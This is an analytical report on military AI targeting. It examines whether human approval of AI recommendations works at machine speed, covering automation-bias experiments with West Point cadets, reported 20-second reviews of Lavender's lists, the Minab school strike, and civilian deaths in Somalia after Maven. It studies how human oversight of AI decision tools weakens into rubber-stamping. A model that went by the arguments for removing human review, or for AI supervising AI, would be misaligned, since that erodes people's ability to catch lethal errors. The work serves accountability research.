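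Much of the delay comes from finishing all the tests before anyone uses the product. A ministry could instead let units run new software alongside their existing method, without acting on the software's output, while testers record its errors. An air-defence system could spend months logging what it would have shot at, with no live missiles attached. That might have exposed a fault like the one in Patriot's classifier, which mistook a friendly jet for a missile. This also provides the comparison with the existing method at little extra cost, although it cannot show how an enemy would respond.

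One of the Pentagon's seven Pace-Setting Projects, Ender's Foundry, aims to speed up AI-enabled simulation and testing, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Simulation could let testers try a detector against thousands of combinations of weather, terrain and decoys in the time a field trial takes to cover a few. But if developers built the simulator from the same data as the detector, it might have the same blind spots, so testers would still need live trials to check it.

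## Whether human approval still works at machine pace

A ministry can test a targeting system to learn how often it is wrong, but some errors will remain when the system is in use. The last person who can catch them is usually the officer who approves the strike. Ministries point to that officer when critics ask what keeps military AI under control, so it matters whether the officer can recognize and reject a wrong recommendation.

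### What a reviewer needs

Human approval works as a check only if the reviewer rejects bad recommendations more often than good ones. An officer who approves everything fails this test, and so does one who rejects one target in ten at random. To pass it, a reviewer needs time, access to the underlying evidence, the skill to question it and the freedom to refuse.

The time an officer needs to review a strike depends on the target. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, describes armed forces using AI to choose targets, decide how much force to apply and assess the likely civilian harm. An officer who approves a strike decides all three at once. The officer may be able to confirm in 30 seconds that a vehicle is a rocket launcher, but may need another drone flight to find out who lives in the house beside it.

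Extra time does little for a reviewer who can't see the evidence behind a recommendation. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in auditing safety-critical systems, says in the AI Now Institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* that a human in the loop "is not always a meaningful mitigation". A language model may draw on thousands of documents, and nobody can reread them all for each target. If the software showed the reviewer only the few most important items, with their dates and links to the originals, it would be selecting the evidence for its own recommendation and might leave out a report that contradicts it.

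People have to know how a machine usually fails, and be able to do the task without it, to doubt it sensibly. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports researchers' warnings that operators who leave the analysis to software for long enough become worse at catching its mistakes. According to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), developers optimise many language models to keep users engaged, which can encourage users to defer to the output rather than question it.

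Reviewers must also be able to refuse approval without being penalized. A captain whose commander tracks approvals per hour will hesitate to send a target back for another look, however much time the rules allow. Commanders can check their own records for this problem. If a tool's recommendations are wrong one time in ten and a reviewer approves 50 in a row, the chance that all 50 were right is about half of one per cent, so the reviewer is almost certainly letting errors through.

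### How long each target could have had

US forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't measure how long someone had to think about each target, because staff can share the work and do much of it beforehand.

Tech Brew puts the staff needed to identify targets in Iran at about 20. That number matches the one from the 18th Airborne Corps's exercises, so it may not describe the headquarters that ran the war. If 20 people did work throughout the first day, they had 480 hours between them, or about 29 minutes per target. Other arrangements would give very different results:

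| Invented arrangement for 1,000 targets | Working time per target |
|---|---:|
| One officer approves them all within 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| Ten officers share the approvals over 24 hours | 14 minutes |
| Twenty people work on them throughout the 24 hours | 29 minutes |
| Twenty people work eight hours a day for the two weeks before | 2 hours 14 minutes |

Staffing 20 desks for 24 hours would take 60 people working eight-hour shifts. The 29 minutes would also have to cover everything the team did, including matching weapons to targets. If five people handled each target in turn, each person would have less than six minutes for it.

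Review time may also be split very unevenly between targets. If the team spent an hour on each of 400 difficult targets, the other 600 would get eight minutes each. Even a long review can go out of date, as the old map entry for the school in Minab did. The strike rate therefore can't show whether review in Iran was careful. A log of when each reviewer opened a file, what they looked at and when they gave approval would be much better evidence.

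### Cadets, the public and an algorithm's advice

Even with enough time, people may trust a machine too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested for both in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, where Resnick Samotin works. They recruited by emailing 529 cadets on a compulsory course and offering a tiny amount of course credit.

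Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They did five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with limits of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. After answering, they usually received advice from what the researchers described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or change it. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, but made the advice right or wrong at random regardless of the description.

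The comparison group was 702 members of the public who had done the same task three years earlier. The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer for themselves:

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
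| Followed wrong AI advice, estimated for rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The estimates for rounds with wrong advice are the most useful, because nobody can show automation bias when the machine is right. By these estimates, cadets followed bad advice about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 17 to 20 per cent. The cadets' true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 12 per cent, since they made only 20 such errors in total.

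The figures for distrust are doubtful. According to the paper, this analysis covers rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant, and the researchers counted 516 of them. But that is almost the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, since 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and received advice in 44 per cent of them, which makes about 519. The researchers therefore seem to have included rounds in which the algorithm agreed with a cadet who was already right. They coded anyone who did not switch after correct advice as having rejected it, so if those rounds were included, many of the 229 "rejections" were cadets keeping a right answer, and the true rate of distrust could be far lower.

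Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in AI and decision-making made the cadets less prone to automation bias, but concede that they can't prove it. The groups also differed in other ways. The public respondents came from nine countries and were surveyed in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. They scored barely better than chance in practice, so taking advice was reasonable for many of them. The estimates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent allow for practice scores, age and sex, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

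The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers called the adviser extensively tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when they said it was still in testing (4.6 per cent), while the public made almost no distinction. A ministry would want its officers to behave like the cadets, provided the label is true, but in the experiment the "tested" advisers were wrong just as often. A supplier that inflated its test results could mislead well-trained reviewers in the same way.

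The public group came from an earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which surveyed 9,000 adults. The samples represented all adults in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom, but only city dwellers in China and Russia. The comparison with cadets used only people aged 25 or under who had attended university. Across the full sample, over-reliance on AI followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little are the most overconfident and those who know more judge better.

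The cadets did know more about AI. Thirty-three of the 236 answered both quiz questions correctly, compared with 25 of the original 9,000. That seems to support the earlier finding, but when Kahn and colleagues analysed cadets and public together, being a cadet significantly predicted whether a person followed wrong advice, while a background in AI did not. The protection may therefore come from something else, such as practice at making decisions under pressure or more interest in recognising aircraft. An army that only gave its officers a course on AI might not get the same result.

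Automation bias could be worse in a headquarters than it was in the experiment. Participants gave an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst using Maven sees a box the software has already drawn. Half of the advice in the experiment was also wrong, and Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. As a targeting tool improves, then, its users may become less likely to catch the errors that remain. The experiment also could not measure what people miss when the machine raises no alert. Opinio Juris adds that existing tests show little about people who work under stress in a hierarchy.

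Crews can also kill people by distrusting a machine that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, carrying 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado trusted a machine that was wrong. A rule always to overrule the machine, or never to, would have prevented only one of the two disasters.

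### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known account of weak review comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the target was a man. They also said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 10 per cent were wrong.

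At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, it would contain about 3,700 people wrongly marked as militants, though the army did not attack everyone on it. The reported check could hardly have found these errors, because it confirmed only that the target was male, which is also true of men with no link to Hamas. Spending ten minutes on that check instead of 20 seconds would not have caught any more of them. To find them, the officer needed to see why Lavender had given the man a high rating.

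The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and military directives.

Researchers also disagree about the 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues write that the early reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect", citing a December 2024 investigation by The Washington Post. They argue that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. Just Security cites the reporting that operators often treated Lavender's recommendations as if they were human decisions, and presents it as a warning about over-reliance.

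Both explanations could be partly right, since commanders can accept a high error rate while their officers hurry. But they call for different remedies. Officers who were rushing needed more time and better evidence, but if commanders had knowingly accepted that one name in ten would be wrong, even a careful officer who followed the rules would have approved many of the wrong names. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that when standing orders tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the senior officers who wrote the orders are responsible, not a biased operator.

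Larger target lists put pressure on reviewers. A former Israeli chief of staff said that an AI system could produce around 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year before its introduction, according to Tech Brew. If it ran every day, it would produce about 730 times as many targets a year. Studying each one as thoroughly as before would take about 730 times as many hours, unless the software also made reviewing faster.

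Better review might not reduce the number of strikes, because software can also find lawful targets faster. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, counts this among the technology's main effects. An officer who corrected every mistake on a list of 100 targets might still approve 90 attacks in a day, whereas staff without the software would have found one target a week.

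### Whether speed and control conflict

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, calls the conflict between speed and control intractable. Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control* reports the argument she made on a panel with two industry figures and a retired British general. Armed forces promise meaningful human control at every point, she said, but the reason for having these systems is "to take the human further out of the loop". People don't process data the way the machines do, so each human step slows the system and gives its owner a reason to remove that step.

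The reviewers who remain then have less time to understand the full situation. Schwarz thinks people are more likely to trust a machine's decision when they have less time to overrule it, so automation bias would grow just as human review became more necessary. This is plausible, but the West Point experiment doesn't settle it because its main results don't compare shorter and longer time limits. Schwarz also worries about how reviewers come to see their targets, since an AI system represents people as objects made of "edges and traces".

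Keith Dear, who runs an AI centre at the technology company Fujitsu, called keeping someone in the loop as warfare speeds up "a choice to lose". Dear expects AI to supervise other AI, with people setting the terms beforehand. Soldiers have to identify a target positively and judge whether an attack is necessary and proportionate. Dear said armed forces could set AI the same tests, and that refusing to delegate to it would be unethical if it did better than people.

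Dear's conclusion depends on being able to measure whether humans or machines do better. Testers can count how many aircraft a system misidentifies, but they have no agreed standard for judging whether ten expected civilian deaths were too many to destroy a given headquarters. Dear also pointed out that people already leave fast stock trading to computers, but nobody can pause a war the way an exchange pauses trading.

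Henry Gates, of the defence AI company Helsing, argued that Britain has to move fast or lose its say in how states regulate autonomous weapons. He accepted the need for human control, which he said depends on how much people delegate, whether they monitor models for drift, and whether they stay in charge of development. These controls are useful, but they operate before or around a strike and don't give the officer approving a particular target any more time. Rupert Jones, a retired general, described command as a race in which the faster side can gain momentum even with imperfect decisions, though he wanted the armed forces to start with back-office uses and build confidence from there.

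Schwarz's argument is most persuasive for tasks in which human judgement takes up most of the time. Where staff spend hours collecting files, software can do that work and leave the reviewer as much time as before, or more. Whether speed and control conflict then depends on how commanders use the time saved. The Air Force team in the MASH experiment used it to take on more taskings, which suggests that the pressure she describes exists even when nobody has decided to weaken human review.

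### What Congress heard in September 2026

The same dispute reached Congress on 16 September 2026, when the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses:

- Amanda Klasing, Amnesty International USA
- Anna Mysyshyn, Institute for Innovative Governance
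- Steven Feldstein, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
- Deborah Brown, Human Rights Watch
- Joe Chapa, Applied Ethics Center, University of Massachusetts Boston

Witnesses at a hearing warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). None of the five witnesses represented the Pentagon or a supplier, so the hearing was better evidence of critics' concerns than of how American officers review targets.

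Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) goes beyond calls for better review and asks companies and states to stop providing AI for the kill chain altogether. More than 200 groups and advocates signed it, and according to CounterVortex's *Rights groups call to end AI in warfare*, they believe that a human in the loop cannot prevent the lethal consequences of faster targeting. A complete halt would avoid rubber-stamping, but it would also take away tools that can protect people, like the detector that picked up a shepherd walking into a planned strike.

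Retired officers defend a middle position in Task & Purpose. Joseph Votel, a former head of US Central Command, favours using AI to help select targets because it can go through far more data than people can. David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. That distinction, though clear on paper, weakens in practice when a tired officer approves every recommendation, because the software then controls the result almost as fully as if it fired by itself.

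In July 2026, lawmakers Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act to ensure that a person makes the final decision when US forces use lethal force, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). That decision could take an hour or only two seconds, so Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published a letter asking Congress to require that operators have "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment".

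### Remedies for weak review

When there is no time for review, people can still set limits in advance, such as restricting a system to one area or one kind of target, or requiring a minimum confidence score. Experience with Patriot supports this approach only partly. The Air Force's ban on firing without permission effectively took Patriot out of the war, and the computer misclassified the Tornado as a missile because of criteria that people had also set in advance. If Kahn and colleagues are right about Lavender, a confidence level that commanders chose beforehand affected every name on the list. One bad rule can do more damage than one careless reviewer, so each rule should be tested more thoroughly than any single target is.

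Rules can also set a minimum time for each review. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which accepts that AI offers tactical advantages, proposes giving a person at least five seconds to decide, with waivers and exceptions for defence. This would prevent instant approval but little else. The West Point cadets had 7 or 10 seconds just to recognise an aircraft, and the 20-second checks reported from Gaza were four times as long as the proposed minimum. Outside emergencies, a much longer minimum looks feasible. If 20 reviewers each spent ten minutes on every target, they could review 2,880 in 24 hours, nearly three times the first day's total in Iran.

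Slower tracks would give most of the review time to the targets where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose 900 of 1,000 targets are radars and launchers in open country and 100 are close to homes. Twenty people could spend ten minutes on each of the 900 and three hours on each of the 100, and still finish in 450 of their 480 hours. The support for this remedy comes more from arithmetic like this than from trials. Its main weakness is that targets can be sorted wrongly. If an old map shows a school as a barracks, the school would go into the fast group. The sorting should therefore take into account the age of the information as well as the distance to the nearest house.

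A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers work separately. If each would miss one wrong target in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only one in a hundred. But a reviewer who knows that a colleague has already approved the target may simply agree. The cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an algorithm (6.1 and 6.5 per cent of rounds), so there is little reason to think people question a colleague more than a machine. Agreement can also mislead, as it did when Patriot shot down a Navy jet in 2003, according to Central Command's account. Both reviewers should record an answer before seeing the other's, preferably after looking at different evidence. This doubles the review hours, so a force may want to keep it for the slower track.

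Recorded reasons would help investigators even if they did not change any decisions. When the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. That answer is hard to reconcile with the assurance Manson received that every piece of data in such systems is tagged. If investigators can't establish whether software was involved, they are unlikely to learn whether an officer questioned it.

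Writing down a reason may also improve the decision, depending on the form's questions. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs against automation bias make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. It also found that explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. On a useful form, reviewers would state which evidence they had opened, how old it was and what would have led them to refuse. At two minutes a target, filling it in would take 33 of the team's 480 hours. Supervisors could then check the answers against the system's logs and easily find an officer who had written "confirmed by drone video" without opening any video.

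## What is known about civilian harm from faster targeting

When reviewers approve a wrong target, civilians may die. Officials say AI makes such mistakes rarer. Cameron Stanley told Congress that AI is often more accurate than an analyst, but he gave no error rate. Klare reports that the White House described all the targets in Iran as legitimate. In the Pentagon's 2024 comparison, human analysts did better than Maven, whose score fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Air Force Times. These results don't support the claim that today's software is more accurate, though they are too old to refute it.

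Accuracy also means different things at different steps of targeting. A missile can hit the building its crew aimed at, which a detector correctly labelled as a building, and still kill a family because a database was wrong about who used it. Better guidance or object recognition would not prevent those deaths.

### The car at Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha, with most of their surveillance trained on the compound. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the casualty-recording group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) recounts that Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said all three were farm labourers driving home from an olive press.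 The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in Manson's book.

Maven correctly detected a vehicle, as its developers had built it to do. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was in deciding who was inside, which a vehicle detector cannot establish. The same kind of software also spotted the shepherd in Somalia, so finding more objects can raise or lower civilian harm, depending on what the force does to identify them before it fires.

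### How a school stayed on the target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in south-east Iran. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) calls the strike the deadliest reported in the war. The school building was once part of the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the two in one compound, and images from 2016 show them separated by a fence, with a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

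An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. These details come from a Bloomberg report, carried by the Los Angeles Times and summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The official database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Decoder writes that the United States had classified the building as a naval facility, but one source told The Washington Post (2026) that the target list had it as a factory.

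The military also had a more general warning. In July, CNN reported that alerts in critical databases had marked intelligence on possible Iranian targets as severely out of date, and that senior commanders had bypassed them. A later CNN report by Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites two sources who said the commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. As described, the alerts concerned the age of the information and did not identify the building as a school, so a commander who ignored them knew that the entry was doubtful but not what was wrong with it.

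Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40 that morning, and the school's staff phoned parents to collect their children. According to witness accounts gathered by Airwars (2026), the first missile struck at about 11.16 or 11.20 and a second shortly afterwards. A Red Crescent doctor said the second hit an area where the principal had moved pupils for safety. Munitions struck at least five buildings in the compound, which suggests planners aimed at the whole site. Imagery and video examined by The New York Times (2026) indicated a precision strike, so the weapons seem to have worked as intended.

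### The death toll

Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or under. Its count is close to that of the prosecutor of Minab County, who lowered the official toll in April after DNA tests and other inquiries. Foreign reports had often used higher figures, including a report by the US broadcaster NPR, carried by Michigan Public (2026), and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

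| Source of the figure | Deaths | Children among them |
|---|---:|---:|
| Airwars, minimum of named dead | 157 | 123 |
| Minab prosecutor, April | 156, including a fetus | 120 pupils |
| Iranian state media, in early reports | 168 | not separated |
| Iranian state media, as cited by Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| Michigan Public, March | at least 165 | "many" |
| Bloomberg Government, May | about 180 | not separated |

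The figure of 182 may count 14 adults twice, by adding them to a total of 168 that already included them. The same mistake could also explain the reports of about 180. Airwars gives a range of 157 to 168. Iran's government has used the deaths for propaganda, which is a reason to check its figures, but its prosecutor's final count was lower than the first, and independent researchers found almost the same number.

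### What AI did and did not do at Minab

Some of the chain of events is well supported. A preliminary US assessment found that American forces were responsible, and officials speaking to several news organisations blamed outdated intelligence. AI almost certainly did not create the wrong entry, since the building became a school before Project Maven existed. Officials told The New York Times that the error was human and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it.

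AI's role on the day is much less clear. The Times reports that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder describes a larger role, reporting that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. None of the reporting from March to July described here establishes whether software proposed the Minab compound, moved it up the list or showed a commander the alert about its age. An official's statement that AI did not cause the error could be true of the database entry even if AI affected what happened to that entry later.

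It is also unclear which checks took place. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes the usual practice for a target chosen in advance. Military lawyers examine the list, and in the last 24 to 48 hours reviewers look at each target again and send anything odd for closer study with computer vision. The military can also order vetting, an optional formal check of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder writes that it remains unclear whether anyone ordered vetting for these strikes. A former intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign.

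### An old error or a hurried one

On one reading, Minab was a familiar kind of accident. Armed forces can strike the wrong target because of outdated data even when they work slowly and without AI. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, killing three people, partly because US databases still listed the embassy at its former address. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. Congress's auditors criticised the target database in 2020, before armed forces began using language models.

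The other reading concerns what happened after the mistake entered the database. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that AI systems can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which officers and lawyers exercise judgement. A staff that can prepare ten times as many targets will draw on ten times as many old entries, and needs more people or better tools to check them. If only preparation gets faster, checking becomes the slow step, and commanders are tempted to skip it.

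These readings are compatible. The old error explains why the school was on the list, and haste may explain why it stayed there. The evidence for haste comes from anonymous sources, but it is specific, and it matters more than whether an algorithm misread a picture. Planners of the Belgrade strike did not know that the address was wrong, but if CNN's sources are right, commanders in the Iran case went ahead despite a warning that some of their information was unreliable.

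The target did not require haste either, since a building cannot move and the United States chose the date of the war. Suppose 200 of the first 1,000 targets had carried an alert and an analyst needed two hours to check each against new images. The checks would have taken 400 hours, or one working week for ten analysts. If Maven saves nearly 4,000 hours in planning 1,000 strikes, as Sankar's comparison implies, the checks would have used about a tenth of the time saved. Commanders could have struck doubtful buildings on the second day or the tenth. Waiting might have meant losing surprise, but surprise mattered most for leaders, aircraft and launchers.

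A third explanation is staff cuts, rather than AI or the speed of battle. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told Associated Press that Pete Hegseth's cuts stopped the center from updating "no-strike lists", which record schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Michigan Public reports that the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams were cut by 90 per cent. Central Command denied having only one person left on this work but gave no number, according to TribLive. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) adds that the administration had lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force and broadened the categories of target. Bryant may be inclined to blame the cuts because he lost colleagues to them. He also said that the lists were already out of date while he was there, so keeping the staff might not have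 saved the school, although someone would have had the job of finding it.

AI might also have found the error. Some targeting experts want software to compare every entry with public sources such as Google Maps and send contradictions to a person. This is a good use of machine scale, because a program can check thousands of entries overnight and a false alarm takes only a few minutes of an analyst's time. But the check would have added one more alert, and commanders had reportedly bypassed the ones they already had. To prevent the strike, the software would have needed to block the target until somebody resolved the contradiction. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

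### The American inquiry

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation into the school strike in Iran in March and assigned it to a general from outside Central Command. The general submitted findings in April, according to lawmakers, and Central Command kept them for review. Central Command's chief said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end". On 13 July lawmakers were still demanding that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A defence official told CNN that month that the investigation was ongoing. Human Rights Watch (2026) had already called the strike a violation of the laws of war.

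By early July, Central Command had also not ordered the last of the three stages in a standard damage assessment, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all the relevant images and other intelligence to work out what happened. Analysts had finished the first two stages within a week and found that the United States was responsible. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation replaced the third stage, and that the findings needed further study because the failures went back years. One of CNN's sources disagreed, saying the investigation and the third stage could have run at the same time.

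The delay matters for later strikes as well as blame. Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the people involved had told investigators, so other commanders still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from it. At the campaign's average rate, US forces would have hit about 2,400 more targets in the week it took to finish even the first two stages. A slower campaign gives a force more time to discover a bad source before using it again. In 2021, after a strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and published details in less than a month.

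### Somalia after Maven arrived

Researchers need to compare many strikes to learn whether AI raises or lowers civilian harm overall, because one disaster can't show this. Somalia is an early case. The Pentagon introduced Maven there in December 2017, at Baledogle Airbase, where US special forces were stationed. It had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from the country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

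Civilian deaths increased after Maven's arrival, according to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), the version of the Airwars investigation that The Intercept published in November. Shabibi found no evidence for advocates' claims that the software reduces harm or makes targeting more accurate.

The rise has at least three other possible causes. The simplest is an increase in strikes. US Africa Command reported 35 in Somalia in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. If every strike had carried the same risk to civilians as in 2017, civilian deaths would have risen by 80 per cent in two years. Deaths per strike are therefore a better measure than total deaths, although Maven may have increased the number of strikes by finding more targets.

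The rules also changed in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, when President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Commanders no longer had to be nearly certain that a strike would kill no civilians. Any comparison that starts before that date mixes the effects of the new software and the new rules. Better recording could also add to the apparent rise, because human rights groups paid more attention to Somalia as strikes increased, and Africa Command began publishing regular civilian casualty reports in 2020. Researchers can reduce this problem by using the same method for both periods, but they cannot interview witnesses whom nobody traced at the time.

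The date Maven arrived is also a poor guide to when it was used. Special operators in Somalia disconnected the software for a time because of its false alarms, so strikes during that gap may not have involved it. Shabibi acknowledges that the number of strikes aided by Maven in Iraq and Syria remains classified. Without a list of the strikes it aided in Somalia, nobody outside the government can compare strikes there that used the software with strikes that did not.

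The rise in civilian deaths in Somalia is therefore weak evidence that Maven killed civilians. It is better evidence that AI did not obviously protect them, since a large protective effect should have been visible as a fall in deaths unless something else hid it. The other possible causes of the rise could also have hidden a small improvement. The Pentagon knows which strikes used AI, so those who say it made strikes more accurate are better placed to prove their claim.

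### Why the number of strikes matters

Even a real improvement in accuracy may not reduce the number of mistakes. The expected number of wrong targets is the number of strikes multiplied by the error rate. At an invented rate of 2 per cent, 100 strikes hit two wrong targets and 1,000 hit 20:

| Strikes | Error rate | Expected wrong targets |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 2% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
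| 1,000 | 0.2% | 2 |

A force that strikes ten times as often has to cut its error rate to a tenth to make no more mistakes than before. Halving the rate would be a good result for any supplier, but the force would still make five times as many mistakes.

The error rate may also change with the number of strikes. Commanders normally begin with the targets they are surest of, so if software lets them go further down the list, the extra targets are likely to be more doubtful. One bad source can also affect many entries, so a large number of strikes may produce clusters of related mistakes rather than isolated ones.

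Civilians also die in strikes on correctly identified targets, because they live or work nearby. Suppose a strike on a wrong target kills five civilians on average and a strike on a correct one kills 0.2. With an error rate of 2 per cent, 1,000 strikes would kill 296 civilians, 100 of them at wrong targets. Halving the error rate would cut the total by only 16 per cent, to 248. In that example, using smaller bombs or waiting until people had left could save more lives than better identification.

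### Fewer errors, or a shorter war

Supporters of fast targeting have two good replies. AI might lower the error rate by a larger factor than it raises the number of strikes, particularly if forces use it to check old records and look for civilians. A faster campaign might also end the war sooner. If 2 per cent of strikes hit the wrong target, a force striking 1,000 targets a day for ten days would hit 200 wrong targets, while one striking 100 a day for 200 days would hit 400. The shorter war would also spare people months of damaged hospitals and power cuts, and destroying a launcher early may save the people its next rocket would have killed.

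The second reply depends on the enemy giving up or losing the means to fight, which a high strike rate doesn't guarantee. Iran had done neither by late November 2026. O'Connor (2026) wrote in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few tankers using the Strait of Hormuz, almost nine months after the first thousand strikes. Steven Feldstein, a witness at the September hearing in Congress, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". A ministry can't count the lives a short war would have saved if the war turns out to be long. But one war can't refute the general claim that faster strikes shorten wars, and a slower campaign against Iran might have lasted even longer.

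### Records that could settle the question

The missing evidence for Minab probably exists. Investigators would need to trace the target from its first database entry to the launch and see what each person had on screen. If Maven tags all its data, as Manson heard, they may be able to tell from its logs whether software proposed or ranked the compound and whether an officer opened the alert.

| Record | What it could show | Likely holder |
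|---|---|---|
| Edit history of the Minab entry | who reviewed it, when, and what they left unchanged | Defense Intelligence Agency |
| Log of the analyst's 2019 note | who could see it and who opened it | the agency that runs the tool |
| Maven and language-model logs | what software proposed, ranked or displayed | Central Command and the Pentagon offices that run Maven |
| Investigators' findings and interviews | why commanders bypassed the alerts | Central Command |
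| List of AI-aided strikes in Somalia | harm with and without the software | Africa Command and special forces |

Investigators can use logs to correct the memories of people who acted under stress. The crew of the *Vincennes* reported that the Iranian airliner was descending before they shot it down, but the ship's recorded data showed that it was climbing. Accounts still differ on the role of the ship's combat system. Lawfare blames it for marking the airliner as a fighter, whereas Kahn and colleagues say it identified the airliner correctly.

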